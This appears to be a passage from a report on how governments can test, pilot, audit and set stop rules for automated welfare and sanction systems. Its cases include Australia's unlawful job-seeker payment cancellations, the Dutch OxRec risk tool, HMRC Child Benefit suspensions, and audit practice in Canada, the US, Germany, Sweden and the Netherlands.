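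Comparing the costs strengthens the case that DEWR should have stopped cancelling payments in September. At the average rate, it cancelled about 350 payments between the lawyers' warning and the pause. If it had stopped at once and the warning had been wrong, it would have paid roughly A$500,000 to people whose payments it could lawfully have cancelled. By continuing, it made some of the country's poorest people bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

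DEWR made no announcement in July and did not tell the Ombudsman until late November. In February 2025 Services Australia was still writing to tell people that their payments might be cancelled if they missed another task. In March DEWR paused further penalties because of failures that, according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025), affected more than 10,000 people.

### A safeguard that parliament required

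The 2022 act also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules on matters such as natural justice, privacy and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted one and consulted on it. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, DEWR put the draft aside to avoid conflicting with the government's general rules for automated decisions, which were still unfinished more than three years later. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued its rules and amended them afterwards.

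The protections in DEWR's draft might not have prevented the cancellations. The draft called for quality assurance of automated processes, but DEWR told the Ombudsman that the draft mostly put existing protections into law, and those had missed the error. Still, a binding rule would have given someone outside the department a reason to ask for proof that the quality assurance worked.

### Compensation and the restart

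DEWR re-examined the cancelled cases and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds. By DEWR's assessment, using the discretion properly would have changed most of the outcomes, although a reviewer looking back may be more generous than an official would have been at the time.

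The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair because it left people to find evidence from up to three years earlier to make up for the agencies' mistake. The 604 people paid by then had received an average of A$1,445, almost exactly four weeks of the basic payment. Anyone who had borrowed money or fallen behind on rent had to make a separate claim.

In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million to repair the system, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), the head of DEWR, wrote that each penalty would return only when he was satisfied that it would operate lawfully. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two penalties, cancelling the payments of people who do not get back in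 touch within four weeks and suspending the payments of people who refuse work. Cancellations for repeated failures remain on hold until officials make those decisions, which DEWR expects in early 2027. The Digital Protections Framework is still a draft.

Welfare groups opposed the restart. The Antipoverty Centre's joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), says the agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause, under the rules that have now resumed. It also quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres, that about 310,000 people had lost payments illegally. The Ombudsman has noted the concern without ruling on it. The centre's later post, *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), says the resumed cancellations could happen without human oversight. In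 *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR had promised to remove automation "where required by law", a narrower commitment than having an official decide every cancellation. If DEWR published its test cases and results, outsiders could judge whether the restart was safe.

### When separate teams code the same law

DEWR's two teams read one word differently, and experiments suggest that this is normal. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed recordings from an hour-long car journey and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. Even a law as simple as a speed limit leaves open whether ten minutes of continuous speeding is one offence or, with a reading every second, 600. One group of programmers worked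 from a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and their results differed less but were still not the same.

Putting lawyers on the team may not be enough. For *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues watched 15 teams turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also had legal experts. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice, often by applying a harsher standard than the law did, and the participants did not recognise their errors. A task like this gives people far less time than a government project would, but DEWR had years and its two teams misunderstood each other in much the same way.

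Agencies could test their coding of a provision by having two teams code it separately and examining every case in which the programs give different results. Witt, Huggins and colleagues did something similar in *Encoding legislation* (2023), in which people with legal training coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Checking the code against shared conventions made their versions more alike, but some disagreements about what the words meant needed a legal answer.

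Two programs can also give the same wrong answer. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have by chance. Two teams working from DEWR's old business rules would both have coded "must", so each team should start from the legislation.

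### Tests that would have caught the error

The first test is to trace the program to the law. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the whole framework in 2025 and asked, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review*, whether the coded rules could clearly be linked to the law and policies behind them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that Deloitte found a mismatch between the system's logic and the legislation, and could give no assurance about the system's decisions.

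Besides tracing each line of code back to the law, reviewers have to take each phrase of the law and look for the step in the software that carries it out. Only this second check reveals a requirement that the software omits. In the cancellation software, a programmer could have matched every line to the right section of the act without finding the gap.

| What the law says after April 2022 | Matching step |
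|---|---|
| The person has repeatedly missed compulsory tasks | The system counts the failures |
| The person has no reasonable excuse | An official records the finding |
| The agency "may" cancel the payment | None |

Lawyers should also write test cases, with the correct answers, before they see how the program works. The person who misses a morning appointment and turns up later would have been a good test case. The correct answer is that an official considers whether to cancel, but the system would have cancelled without that step.

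Ordinary test cases often miss faults like the one DEWR found in September 2024, when it discovered that the system was counting the four weeks people have to get back in touch from the wrong date. Suppose an agency tells someone on 1 May that they missed a task, and on 3 May that they must get back in touch. They have until 31 May to do so, but the software would have cancelled their payment on 29 May. A test in which both notices arrive on the same day would pass despite the error.

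Another check is to review again cases that the agency has already decided. DEWR could have asked a lawyer to decide a few old cancellations again under the new wording. If the lawyer had disagreed in two-thirds of cases, as DEWR's later review implies, the chance of five cases all showing no problem would have been one in 243 (1/3 to the fifth power). Comparing the program's results with the earlier decisions would not have exposed the error, because those decisions followed the old law and would have matched perfectly.

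### Running a system without letting it act

Before a new system takes effect, an agency can run it beside its officials for a while. The system records what it would have done, the officials decide without seeing its answer, and someone investigates each disagreement. A small calculation shows how many cases this needs. If the system is wrong in a share p of cases, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives:

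**n ≈ 3 ÷ p**

To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1 percent of decisions are wrong, an agency needs to check about 300 cases and find no errors. For 0.1 percent, it needs to check about 3,000.

Those numbers are too optimistic if errors occur in clusters. In the earlier example, one monthly data delivery in ten was faulty, so a three-month trial would have a 73 percent chance of including no faulty deliveries. The trial should run long enough to include unusual periods, such as the end of the tax year, and the agency should also test the system with deliberately incomplete data.

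Testing a system against officials' decisions is also only reliable if the officials are right. Staff at Services Australia did not ask the second question either, so the old software would have matched their decisions almost every time. Lawyers or tribunal members who do not work from the agency's manual should make at least some of the comparison decisions.

After that, the agency can start with a small group. Amsterdam did this in 2023 with Smart Check, a machine-learning model meant to select welfare applications for investigation, as Lighthouse Reports and *MIT Technology Review* described in 2025. An early version had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city adjusted the model until its test results looked fair, then tried it on real applications. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.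 Years of work produced no usable system, but the city found a bias that its earlier tests had missed, before using the model on every applicant.

A pilot is of little use if the agency then launches something different, as HMRC did after its Child Benefit pilot. Managers should also write down before a pilot begins which results would make them stop, because Robodebt went ahead despite its pilot's poor results.

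### After every change

Repairs can cause errors too. In April 2020, DEWR discovered that its software had been keeping some people in the penalty zone for too long since its launch in 2018. It released fixes for this and a related fault in August and September 2023, by which time the two faults had affected 1,165 people. The fixes created a new fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people before DEWR corrected it in April 2024.

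Travellers to Canada had to use an app called ArriveCAN during the pandemic. Canada's Auditor General reported in 2024 that the border agency had released 177 versions of the app, often with little or no record of testing. A release in June 2022 wrongly told about 10,000 travellers to quarantine.

The usual remedy is to keep every test case and rerun them all after each change, which takes a computer minutes. This protects against faulty repairs, but it would not have helped when the law changed from "must" to "may". The old software would have passed all the old tests because their expected answers were also out of date. When the law changes, a lawyer has to review the tests before anyone runs them.

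An agency can make this manageable by keeping an index that links each section of the law to the code and test cases that depend on it. When a bill amends a section, the index shows which code and tests need review, and the legal officer withdraws the certificate for those parts until the review is done. If the review is not finished when the new law takes effect, officials can make the affected decisions by hand. That would have been easy with fewer than 40 cancellations a month.

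When an agency introduces new data or a new model, it needs to run the old and new versions on the same cases and read those in which the answer changes. Suppose a retrained model decides 100,000 cases, corrects 3,000 of the old model's errors and makes 2,000 new ones. Its accuracy is one percentage point higher, but 2,000 people who got the right decision from the old model would now get the wrong one.

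### Canada's questionnaire and four levels

All of these tests check whether a program does what it should, while an impact assessment examines how the program will affect people. Some governments use the assessment to decide which other safeguards the program needs. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, works this way for federal departments. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including programs that follow fixed rules, so it would apply to a Canadian version of the Targeted Compliance Framework.

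The department answers the questionnaire mentioned earlier, which covers risks and precautions, and must publish the result before it launches the system. The answers produce a score, which determines the level.

| Level | Score | Expected effect | Who makes the final decision? | Outside experts | Who approves the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none | May be the computer | None | No special approval |
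| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | May be the computer | At least one | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person | At least one | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person | At least two | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Higher levels also require more staff training and a backup plan. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit must receive a meaningful explanation.

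The difference between Levels II and III matters most for sanctions, because only Level III requires a person to make the final decision. A department can influence which of the two levels applies. If it scores at least 80 percent on the questions about precautions, the questionnaire lowers its risk score by 15 percent. A system with a risk score of 58 percent would then fall to about 49 percent, moving from Level III to Level II. That is reasonable if the precautions work, but the department describes them itself before anyone has used the system.

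Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. That list does not include amendments to the law, and neither does the Australian guidance. The directive requires departments to consult their lawyers from the start of a project, but this may not be enough, since DEWR also consulted its lawyers.

Canada has also published a register of its AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe what the technology does but include little about how much discretion officials keep, what training they receive or how uncertain the results are. Das and colleagues studied the register, not the systems themselves, so officials may have more discretion than the entries show. Someone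 who has been sanctioned still cannot find out from the register whether anyone could have stopped the decision.

### The American and European rules

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing a benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data quality, likely effects and costs. The assessment must also include the results of an independent review and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. Agencies must then monitor the system, train its operators, and offer people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

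The signature is a good idea because the person who signs cannot later say that another team was responsible for the risk. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the rules. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously hinder important work, and small, temporary pilots are exempt. A pilot that stops people's payments can harm each of them as much as a full launch would, so the exemption makes most sense for trials in which the system's decisions do not take effect.

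The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. They must also explain who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to a supervisory authority and update the assessment if any of these details change. The EU has postponed this duty along with other high-risk rules.

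The AI Act and the American memorandum both exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so neither would have covered DEWR's cancellations. Such software is easier to test than a learned model, which is a fair reason to require less paperwork for it, but DEWR did not do that testing.

### Do agencies answer honestly?

Many agencies never assess the risks of their AI systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2024 that Dutch central government bodies had not done this for more than half of theirs. American agencies have struggled even to list their systems. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

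Completed assessments can rest on a mistaken premise. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England examined the data protection impact assessment that South Wales Police had written for live facial recognition. The court found the assessment inadequate because it assumed that the force's use of the technology respected the right to privacy, and the court held that it did not. The force had also never made sure that the software was free of bias by race or sex. Its officers may have acted in good faith, as Services Australia's quality checkers did. People filling in a form tend to record what they already believe about their system.

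They may also underestimate how much it will hurt, as HMRC did with its travel checks. A department answering the Canadian questionnaire could describe a four-week loss of benefits as moderate and reversible, because it can repay the money, and so place the loss in Level II. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the effect of losing income support potentially catastrophic. The department would get a better estimate by asking people who live on the benefit what a month without it would do to them than by relying on its project team.

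The quality of an assessment seems to depend on who carries it out. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) compares how two American departments, under the same legal duty, assessed the privacy risks of putting radio chips in travel documents. The Department of Homeland Security, which had a privacy officer with expert staff, produced a serious analysis, while the State Department's was cursory. The comparison covers only two departments, which also differed in other ways, but it supports giving the work to people whose careers do not depend on the launch.

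The form could also require evidence instead of assurances. If asked in 2022 whether the system complied with the law, DEWR would sincerely have said yes. But if it had been required to attach the current text of the law, the step that carries out each phrase and the lawyers' test results, it would have had to leave the entry for the word "may" blank.

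## Auditing a system while it runs

Tests before launch cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Once a system is running, auditors can also check its decisions about real people. An audit can ask three different questions:

- Does the program follow its specification, meaning the written rules it is supposed to carry out?
- Does the specification follow the law?
- Are the outcomes right for the people affected?

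OxRec, a Dutch risk tool, had problems with errors, oversight and audit. The probation service used it about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether suspects and offenders would commit another crime, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). OxRec did not impose sanctions itself, but staff used its scores when they advised judges.

In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate compared the software with the published scientific model and found that the service had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison. The service had also given drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. Both mistakes dated from the launch in 2018, even though the correct formula was public.

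The model had a legal problem that better programming would not have solved. It used a person's income and neighbourhood, which can disadvantage people with a migration background. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers using such variables unlawful without extra precautions, and the inspectorate found that the service had taken none.

The model also suited Dutch offenders poorly. Its developers had built it from records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the Dutch service defined 11 of the model's 13 variables differently. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the model scored the reoffender higher about 75 percent of the time in Sweden and 68 percent in the Netherlands, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

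| Question | What the auditor compares | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program follow its specification? | The code with the written rules | A wrong rule |
| Does the specification follow the law? | The written rules with the legislation | Coding mistakes and bad data |
| Are the outcomes right? | Decisions with the facts about real people | Rare errors |

An agency that checks its results only against its own rules cannot discover that the rules are unlawful. If Robodebt's staff had recalculated 1,000 debts by averaging annual pay, all 1,000 might have matched the computer's figures, and the staff would have reported no errors. DEWR's routine tests of its job-seeker penalties had the same weakness.

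### How to draw a random sample

The inspectorate ran the possible combinations of answers through a faulty and a correct version of the OxRec model. The two versions gave different risk categories for about 21 percent of combinations for general reoffending and about 6 percent for violent reoffending. Some combinations are much more common among real offenders than others, so the simulation does not show how many people received the wrong category. DutchNews.nl reports that OxRec was wrong 20 percent of the time, which is a broader claim than the inspectorate's finding supports.

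To find that out, an auditor needs a random sample of real decisions. For sanctions, the audit has five steps:

1. List every sanction from the period, whether or not anyone appealed.
2. Draw cases from the list at random.
3. Give officials the evidence in each case, without the system's answer, and have them decide it afresh under the legislation.
4. Investigate every disagreement between the officials and the system.
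5. Calculate the share of sanctions that were wrong.

Hiding the system's answer from the officials who review the files protects the audit from automation bias. The officials could still guess the answer if they knew that every file came from a list of sanctions, so the auditor should mix in files on some people the system did not sanction. Those files can also reveal violators the system missed.

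Sanctions need their own sample because they are usually a small share of all decisions. The example agency makes one million decisions and flags 28,800 people. If it sanctioned everyone it flagged, a random sample of 1,825 decisions would include only about 53 sanctions.

The number of cases to check depends on how precise the answer has to be:

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²**

Here n is the number of cases, p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95 percent confidence. For an error rate of about 5 percent and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825. One official spending half an hour on each case would need about seven months to review them. A margin of two points requires only about 456 cases.

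A sample of 1,825 sanctions gives nearly the same precision whether an agency imposes 100,000 or ten million, so large agencies can afford this audit most easily.

Correlated errors don't make the estimate unreliable if the auditor samples from the whole period. If a bad data delivery caused thousands of mistakes in March, a random sample of the year's decisions will include March cases in the right proportion, while a sample of June decisions would miss them all. The estimate applies only to the year sampled, and a later bad delivery could cause more errors.

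### Errors that a random sample misses

If officials check 300 cases and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1 percent, by the same calculation as for a trial run. But suppose a fault affects only 0.1 percent of cases. The chance that it is absent from the sample is:

**(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74**

The audit would miss the fault about 74 percent of the time, even though the fault would harm 100 people in 100,000 sanctions. A sample of 1,825 would still miss it 16 percent of the time. When the larger sample did include affected people, there would usually be only one to three of them, and their cases could easily look like unrelated errors.

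An auditor who knows where errors are likely can divide the caseload into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. In 2025, HMRC suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants, 826 of them in Northern Ireland. A simple random sample of 300 would have included about ten claimants from Northern Ireland, too few for a reliable estimate. A sample of 100 from Northern Ireland and 300 from the rest of the UK would probably have shown that about 90 percent of the Northern Ireland suspensions were wrong.

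The auditor then has to weight each group by its real size. Suppose 90 of the 100 Northern Ireland suspensions were wrong and 180 of the other 300. Simply adding the two samples together would give an error rate of 67.5 percent. Northern Ireland had only 3.5 percent of the cases, so the correct estimate is:

**(0.035 × 90%) + (0.965 × 60%) ≈ 61%**

To find faults that affect even smaller groups, auditors need to look for particular situations. They could search a travel-matching system for people who came home by ferry, or for twins who share a birthday and an address. These searches can reveal a fault that affects 100 people in a million, but they don't show how common errors are overall, because the auditor chose the cases for being unusual.

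### When auditors are unsure or wrong

Officials who decide cases afresh also make mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the officials are independently wrong in 3 percent. If each case has only two possible outcomes, the officials and the system will disagree in about 7.7 percent of cases. An auditor who counted every disagreement as a system error would overstate the system's error rate by about half. A second official should therefore settle the disagreements. Giving some cases to two officials separately would also show how often officials disagree.

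Missing evidence can create more uncertainty about the error rate than sampling does. Suppose officials check 1,825 sanctions, find that 91 were wrong, and cannot determine whether another 183 were right because the people have moved or lost their documents. The error rate could then be anywhere from 5 percent, if all the unresolved sanctions were right, to 15 percent, if all of them were wrong. The auditor should publish both limits. Counting the unresolved sanctions as correct would repeat the mistake of presuming people guilty when evidence is missing.

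### How American agencies check refusals

The United States has audited samples of benefit decisions for decades. For SNAP, the food benefit, states review about 50,000 household files a year and the federal agriculture department re-examines about half of them, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*, a local news report. These reviews measure payment errors for households that receive the benefit.

States also measure how well they handle refusals, terminations and suspensions, in which the household receives nothing. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that this measure covers the notice, procedure and timing as well as the decision. In the 2023 fiscal year, 44.5 percent of these cases contained at least one error, up from 23 percent in 2016. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases.

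Quoting 44.5 percent as the share of wrongful refusals would overstate that share by a factor of more than two. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists 2024 rates of 82 percent for Georgia and 18 percent for Idaho. The gap could reflect wrong decisions, bad letters or both.

According to USDA, a recent law will require states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more to cover between 5 and 15 percent of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. Wrongly refusing a household does not raise this rate, because the household receives no payment. States therefore have a new financial reason to refuse doubtful applications, unless wrongful refusals become equally expensive for them.

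Unemployment insurance has a similar audit, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, which the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* describes as a statistical survey. States sample paid claims and three groups of refusals, which are based on earlier earnings, how the person left the job, and continuing conditions such as being available for work. Because the refusals are grouped by reason, their error rates don't show whether computers or officials make more mistakes.

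A template report from the U.S. Department of Labor shows how imprecise a small sample is. A placeholder state, "State ZZ", refuses 63,255 people over continuing conditions and checks 132 of those cases. The estimated rate of improper refusals is 11.8 percent, with a margin of error of 5.9 points, so the state might have wrongly refused anywhere from about 3,700 to 11,200 people.

The same report gives an error rate of 0.76 percent for refusals over how people left their jobs, which corresponds to one error in 131 cases. Its margin of error of 1.48 points would put the lowest plausible rate below zero, which is impossible. The usual formula is unreliable when a sample contains very few errors. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.2 percent, almost twice the limit based on the report's margin.

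These samples also leave out some people who receive nothing. *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a federal description of the sampling design, limits the refusals to formal, documented decisions, so auditors cannot sample someone who gives up on a confusing online form. Even so, NELP's *A State of Improper Denial* (2025), a guide by an American workers' rights group, says a high rate of improper denials can point to a wider problem in how a state collects information or decides who is entitled.

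### Random selection in German tax law

Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code lets tax authorities use automated risk-management systems to decide which returns need an official's attention. Authorities that use these systems must select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine fully, let officials pick out cases themselves, and regularly review whether the system still works as intended.

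Without random selection, officials would never learn about errors in returns that the system does not mark as suspicious. German tax officials must also consider facts in the taxpayer's favour, so a full examination can show that a taxpayer is about to pay too much.

The law does not say what number is sufficient. It also forbids the authorities from publishing details of the system if doing so could endanger fair and lawful taxation. This secrecy makes it harder for people to work out which false claims will escape attention, and for outsiders to judge whether the random sample is large enough. An agency could publish the size of the sample and the error rate without revealing how its risk system selects returns.

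### When to stop the system

A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, under which an agency suspends automated sanctions. Without one, managers have to decide during a crisis whether the evidence justifies a suspension, often after they have promised savings.

Suppose an agency imposes 10,000 sanctions a month, checks 300 of them at random, and will accept an error rate of 5 percent. At that rate, it would expect to find about 15 errors in the sample, but chance alone will sometimes produce 20. The table shows how three thresholds would perform if the error rate stayed at 5 percent and if it doubled to 10 percent.

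| Stop if the sample contains at least | False alarm at a 5 percent error rate | Chance of stopping in the first month at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 errors | About every 8 months | 98% |
| 24 errors | About every 5 years | 90% |
| 28 errors | About every 65 years | 68% |

A threshold of 24 seems a reasonable compromise. After an alarm, the agency could pause sanctions for a week and check another 300 cases. If the alarm was false, the pause might delay 9,500 correct sanctions, which would cost about £257,000 at the Child Benefit rate of £27.05 a week. This would happen about once every five years. If the error rate doubled, the system would impose an extra 500 wrongful sanctions every month until somebody noticed.

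A small audit is enough to show that a system is very inaccurate. About 61 percent of HMRC's 2025 suspensions were wrong, so a random sample of 20 would have contained about 12 errors, and officials could have checked the whole sample in a day or two.

Sampling takes time, so the agency should watch other signals too.

| Signal | Example of a threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the random sample | 24 or more in 300 cases | Misses faults that affect few people |
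| Overturned decisions | 47 or more in a month when 30 is normal | Most wronged people never appeal |
| Volume of sanctions | 25 percent above or below the same month last year | Misses faults that leave the total unchanged |

If appeals were independent, the number of overturned decisions would rise from 30 to 47 by chance only about once in 30 years. The number could also rise because the agency had improved its letters, so after an increase the cases should be examined urgently before anyone blames the program. The reasons appeals succeed matter more than the total. Five successful appeals about ferry journeys in one week would justify suspending the travel rule, even in a month with few appeals overall. If the rule is ruled unlawful, the agency should stop using it at once.

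The number of flags is the quickest sign of an error because the agency can count them before any sanction takes effect. If the file of return journeys were incomplete, many more people would appear to have emigrated, and the count would jump the same day. But a threshold on the number of flags would have missed HMRC's accidental search of five years of travel, which hardly changed the proportion of claimants matched.

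Stopping a system can also cause harm. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) noted that after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The probation service had said that halting OxRec would seriously disrupt its work, but the justice inspectorate recommended suspending it if the service could not repair it quickly. The service had stopped using OxRec by February 2026.

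An agency can limit this disruption by planning the manual process in advance. It can also stop the automatic sanctions without switching off the whole system. For example, a travel match could keep selecting people for letters while officials decide whether to suspend any payments, so the agency would still find violators during the investigation.

### The records an auditor needs

The inspectorate could date OxRec's faults to 2018 because the probation service had kept the code, the design document and a history of software versions. For each sanction, an auditor needs records of:

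- the data the system used, as they stood on that day
- the version of the rule or model, and any cut-off score
- the reason for the classification
- what officials did, including any decision to override the system
- the notice, the person's reply and the result of any appeal

Auditors can easily overlook the date of the data. Suppose an agency sanctions a man because a register lists the wrong address for him, and later corrects the register. If the correction erases the old entry, an auditor who reruns the program will get the right result and may conclude that the original sanction had no sound explanation, or that somebody entered it by mistake.

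*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that an agency may keep enough information to repeat a decision but not enough to judge it. In the ferry case, rerunning the program would cancel the woman's payments again. To see why that was wrong, the auditor would also need a record that the travel data covered only flights. The paper's comparison is theoretical, but it suggests that decisions made by fixed-rule systems are much easier to reconstruct than those made by learned models, because the rule and the data are enough to reproduce the result.

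Detailed records create a privacy risk, since the example agency would hold histories of a million people, most of whom it never sanctioned. Solozobov proposes keeping full records for some decisions and shorter ones for others. An agency could keep the full record for every sanction and for a random sample of other cases, which would be enough for most audits.

Auditors also need to know that nobody has changed the records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes running a model on protected hardware that produces a signed record of the input, the model version and the result. An auditor could then confirm which version the agency had used without seeing how the model worked. The proposal concerns research grants, but similar records could help auditors check an agency's secret fraud model. They would not show that a decision was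 right, because the hardware would also sign a faulty model's results.

### What public auditors have found

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) reports that 13 agencies made 148 million decisions in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automated. None used AI. If one in 1,000 of the automated decisions was wrong, there would be 121,000 mistakes a year.

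The office looked closely at parental benefit, income tax and learner driving permits. It found that automation had sped up decisions without raising administrative costs, and had made the treatment of cases more uniform. It recommended that the transport agency consider automating more of its permit decisions. The three agencies worked systematically to keep their IT systems functioning, but they rarely checked whether fully automated decisions were correct, and in some cases they had no clear, readable record of the automated process.

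The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms in 2022 against a list of basic requirements, and only three met them all. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so they could not rule out that somebody had changed either. The office responsible for identity data could not check for itself whether its algorithm assessed passport photographs correctly. The auditors chose the nine partly for their risk and effect on people, so the two-thirds failure rate may not apply to Dutch government algorithms as a whole.

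One of the three algorithms that passed matches traffic fines to number plates, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Passing the audit would not have helped Mrs M., because a well-managed program can correctly match a plate to a register entry that is wrong. An audit would need to include the register to find her problem.

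More recent inquiries have focused on different questions. The Dutch inspectorate mainly checked whether software met its specification, the Commonwealth Ombudsman checked whether Australia's job-seeker penalties complied with the law, and the National Audit Office looked at outcomes for Child Benefit claimants. An agency that commissioned only one kind of audit could have missed what the others found.

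Later events can also undercut an auditor's recommendation. In 2020 the Swedish auditors advised the Social Insurance Agency to continue introducing checks based on risk profiles. Computer Weekly reports that, according to the Swedish data protection authority, the agency has since suspended a risk profile and has no current plan to resume it. Risk profiles may be a sensible way to prevent wrong payments, but auditors who recommend them should also ask for evidence of how they affect the people selected.

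### Systems that outsiders don't know about

An outside auditor can only audit systems it knows about. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 Dutch government bodies used or had used 433 AI systems, but had published only 5 percent of them in the national Algorithm Register. Many of the missing systems may have been harmless, since 167 of the 433 were experimental. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

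In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the review of 23 agencies mentioned earlier. For the review, the office searched the agencies' websites and outside sources.

| What the review found | Agencies |
|---|---|
| The agency disclosed that it automated decisions | 4 |
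| The agency did not disclose it, but outside evidence suggested that it did | 2 |
| No evidence either way | 17 |

The 17 agencies may not be hiding anything, because an agency with the legal power to automate decisions does not necessarily use it. The OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they do. It tested whether a member of the public could find out with simple searches, and for most agencies they could not.

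IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes one of the two undisclosed cases. A regulator said publicly that it did not use AI without human oversight, but the official notes to one of its legal instruments showed that a computer calculated fees in its online portal. Both may be true, since a fee calculator need not use AI. Robodebt's averaging formula could have escaped notice in the same way, so a public register should cover every program that makes significant decisions, however simple it is.

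Australian disclosure should improve somewhat. According to *ICON alert edition 30*, the OAIC has since updated its guidance to reflect the review's recommendations. Gliddon and Pollock (2026) report in *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* that, from 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also describe the kinds of significant decisions computer programs make with personal information. An auditor can learn from a general statement in a privacy policy that a system exists, but the statement may not identify the rule behind a particular debt.

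Listing a system in a public register is only a first step towards auditing it. Das and colleagues did not search for systems missing from Canada's federal register, so their study cannot show how many were left out. The fields they describe include each system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, but not its error rate. If the register also gave the date and result of each system's latest random-sample audit, readers could see which systems had never had one.
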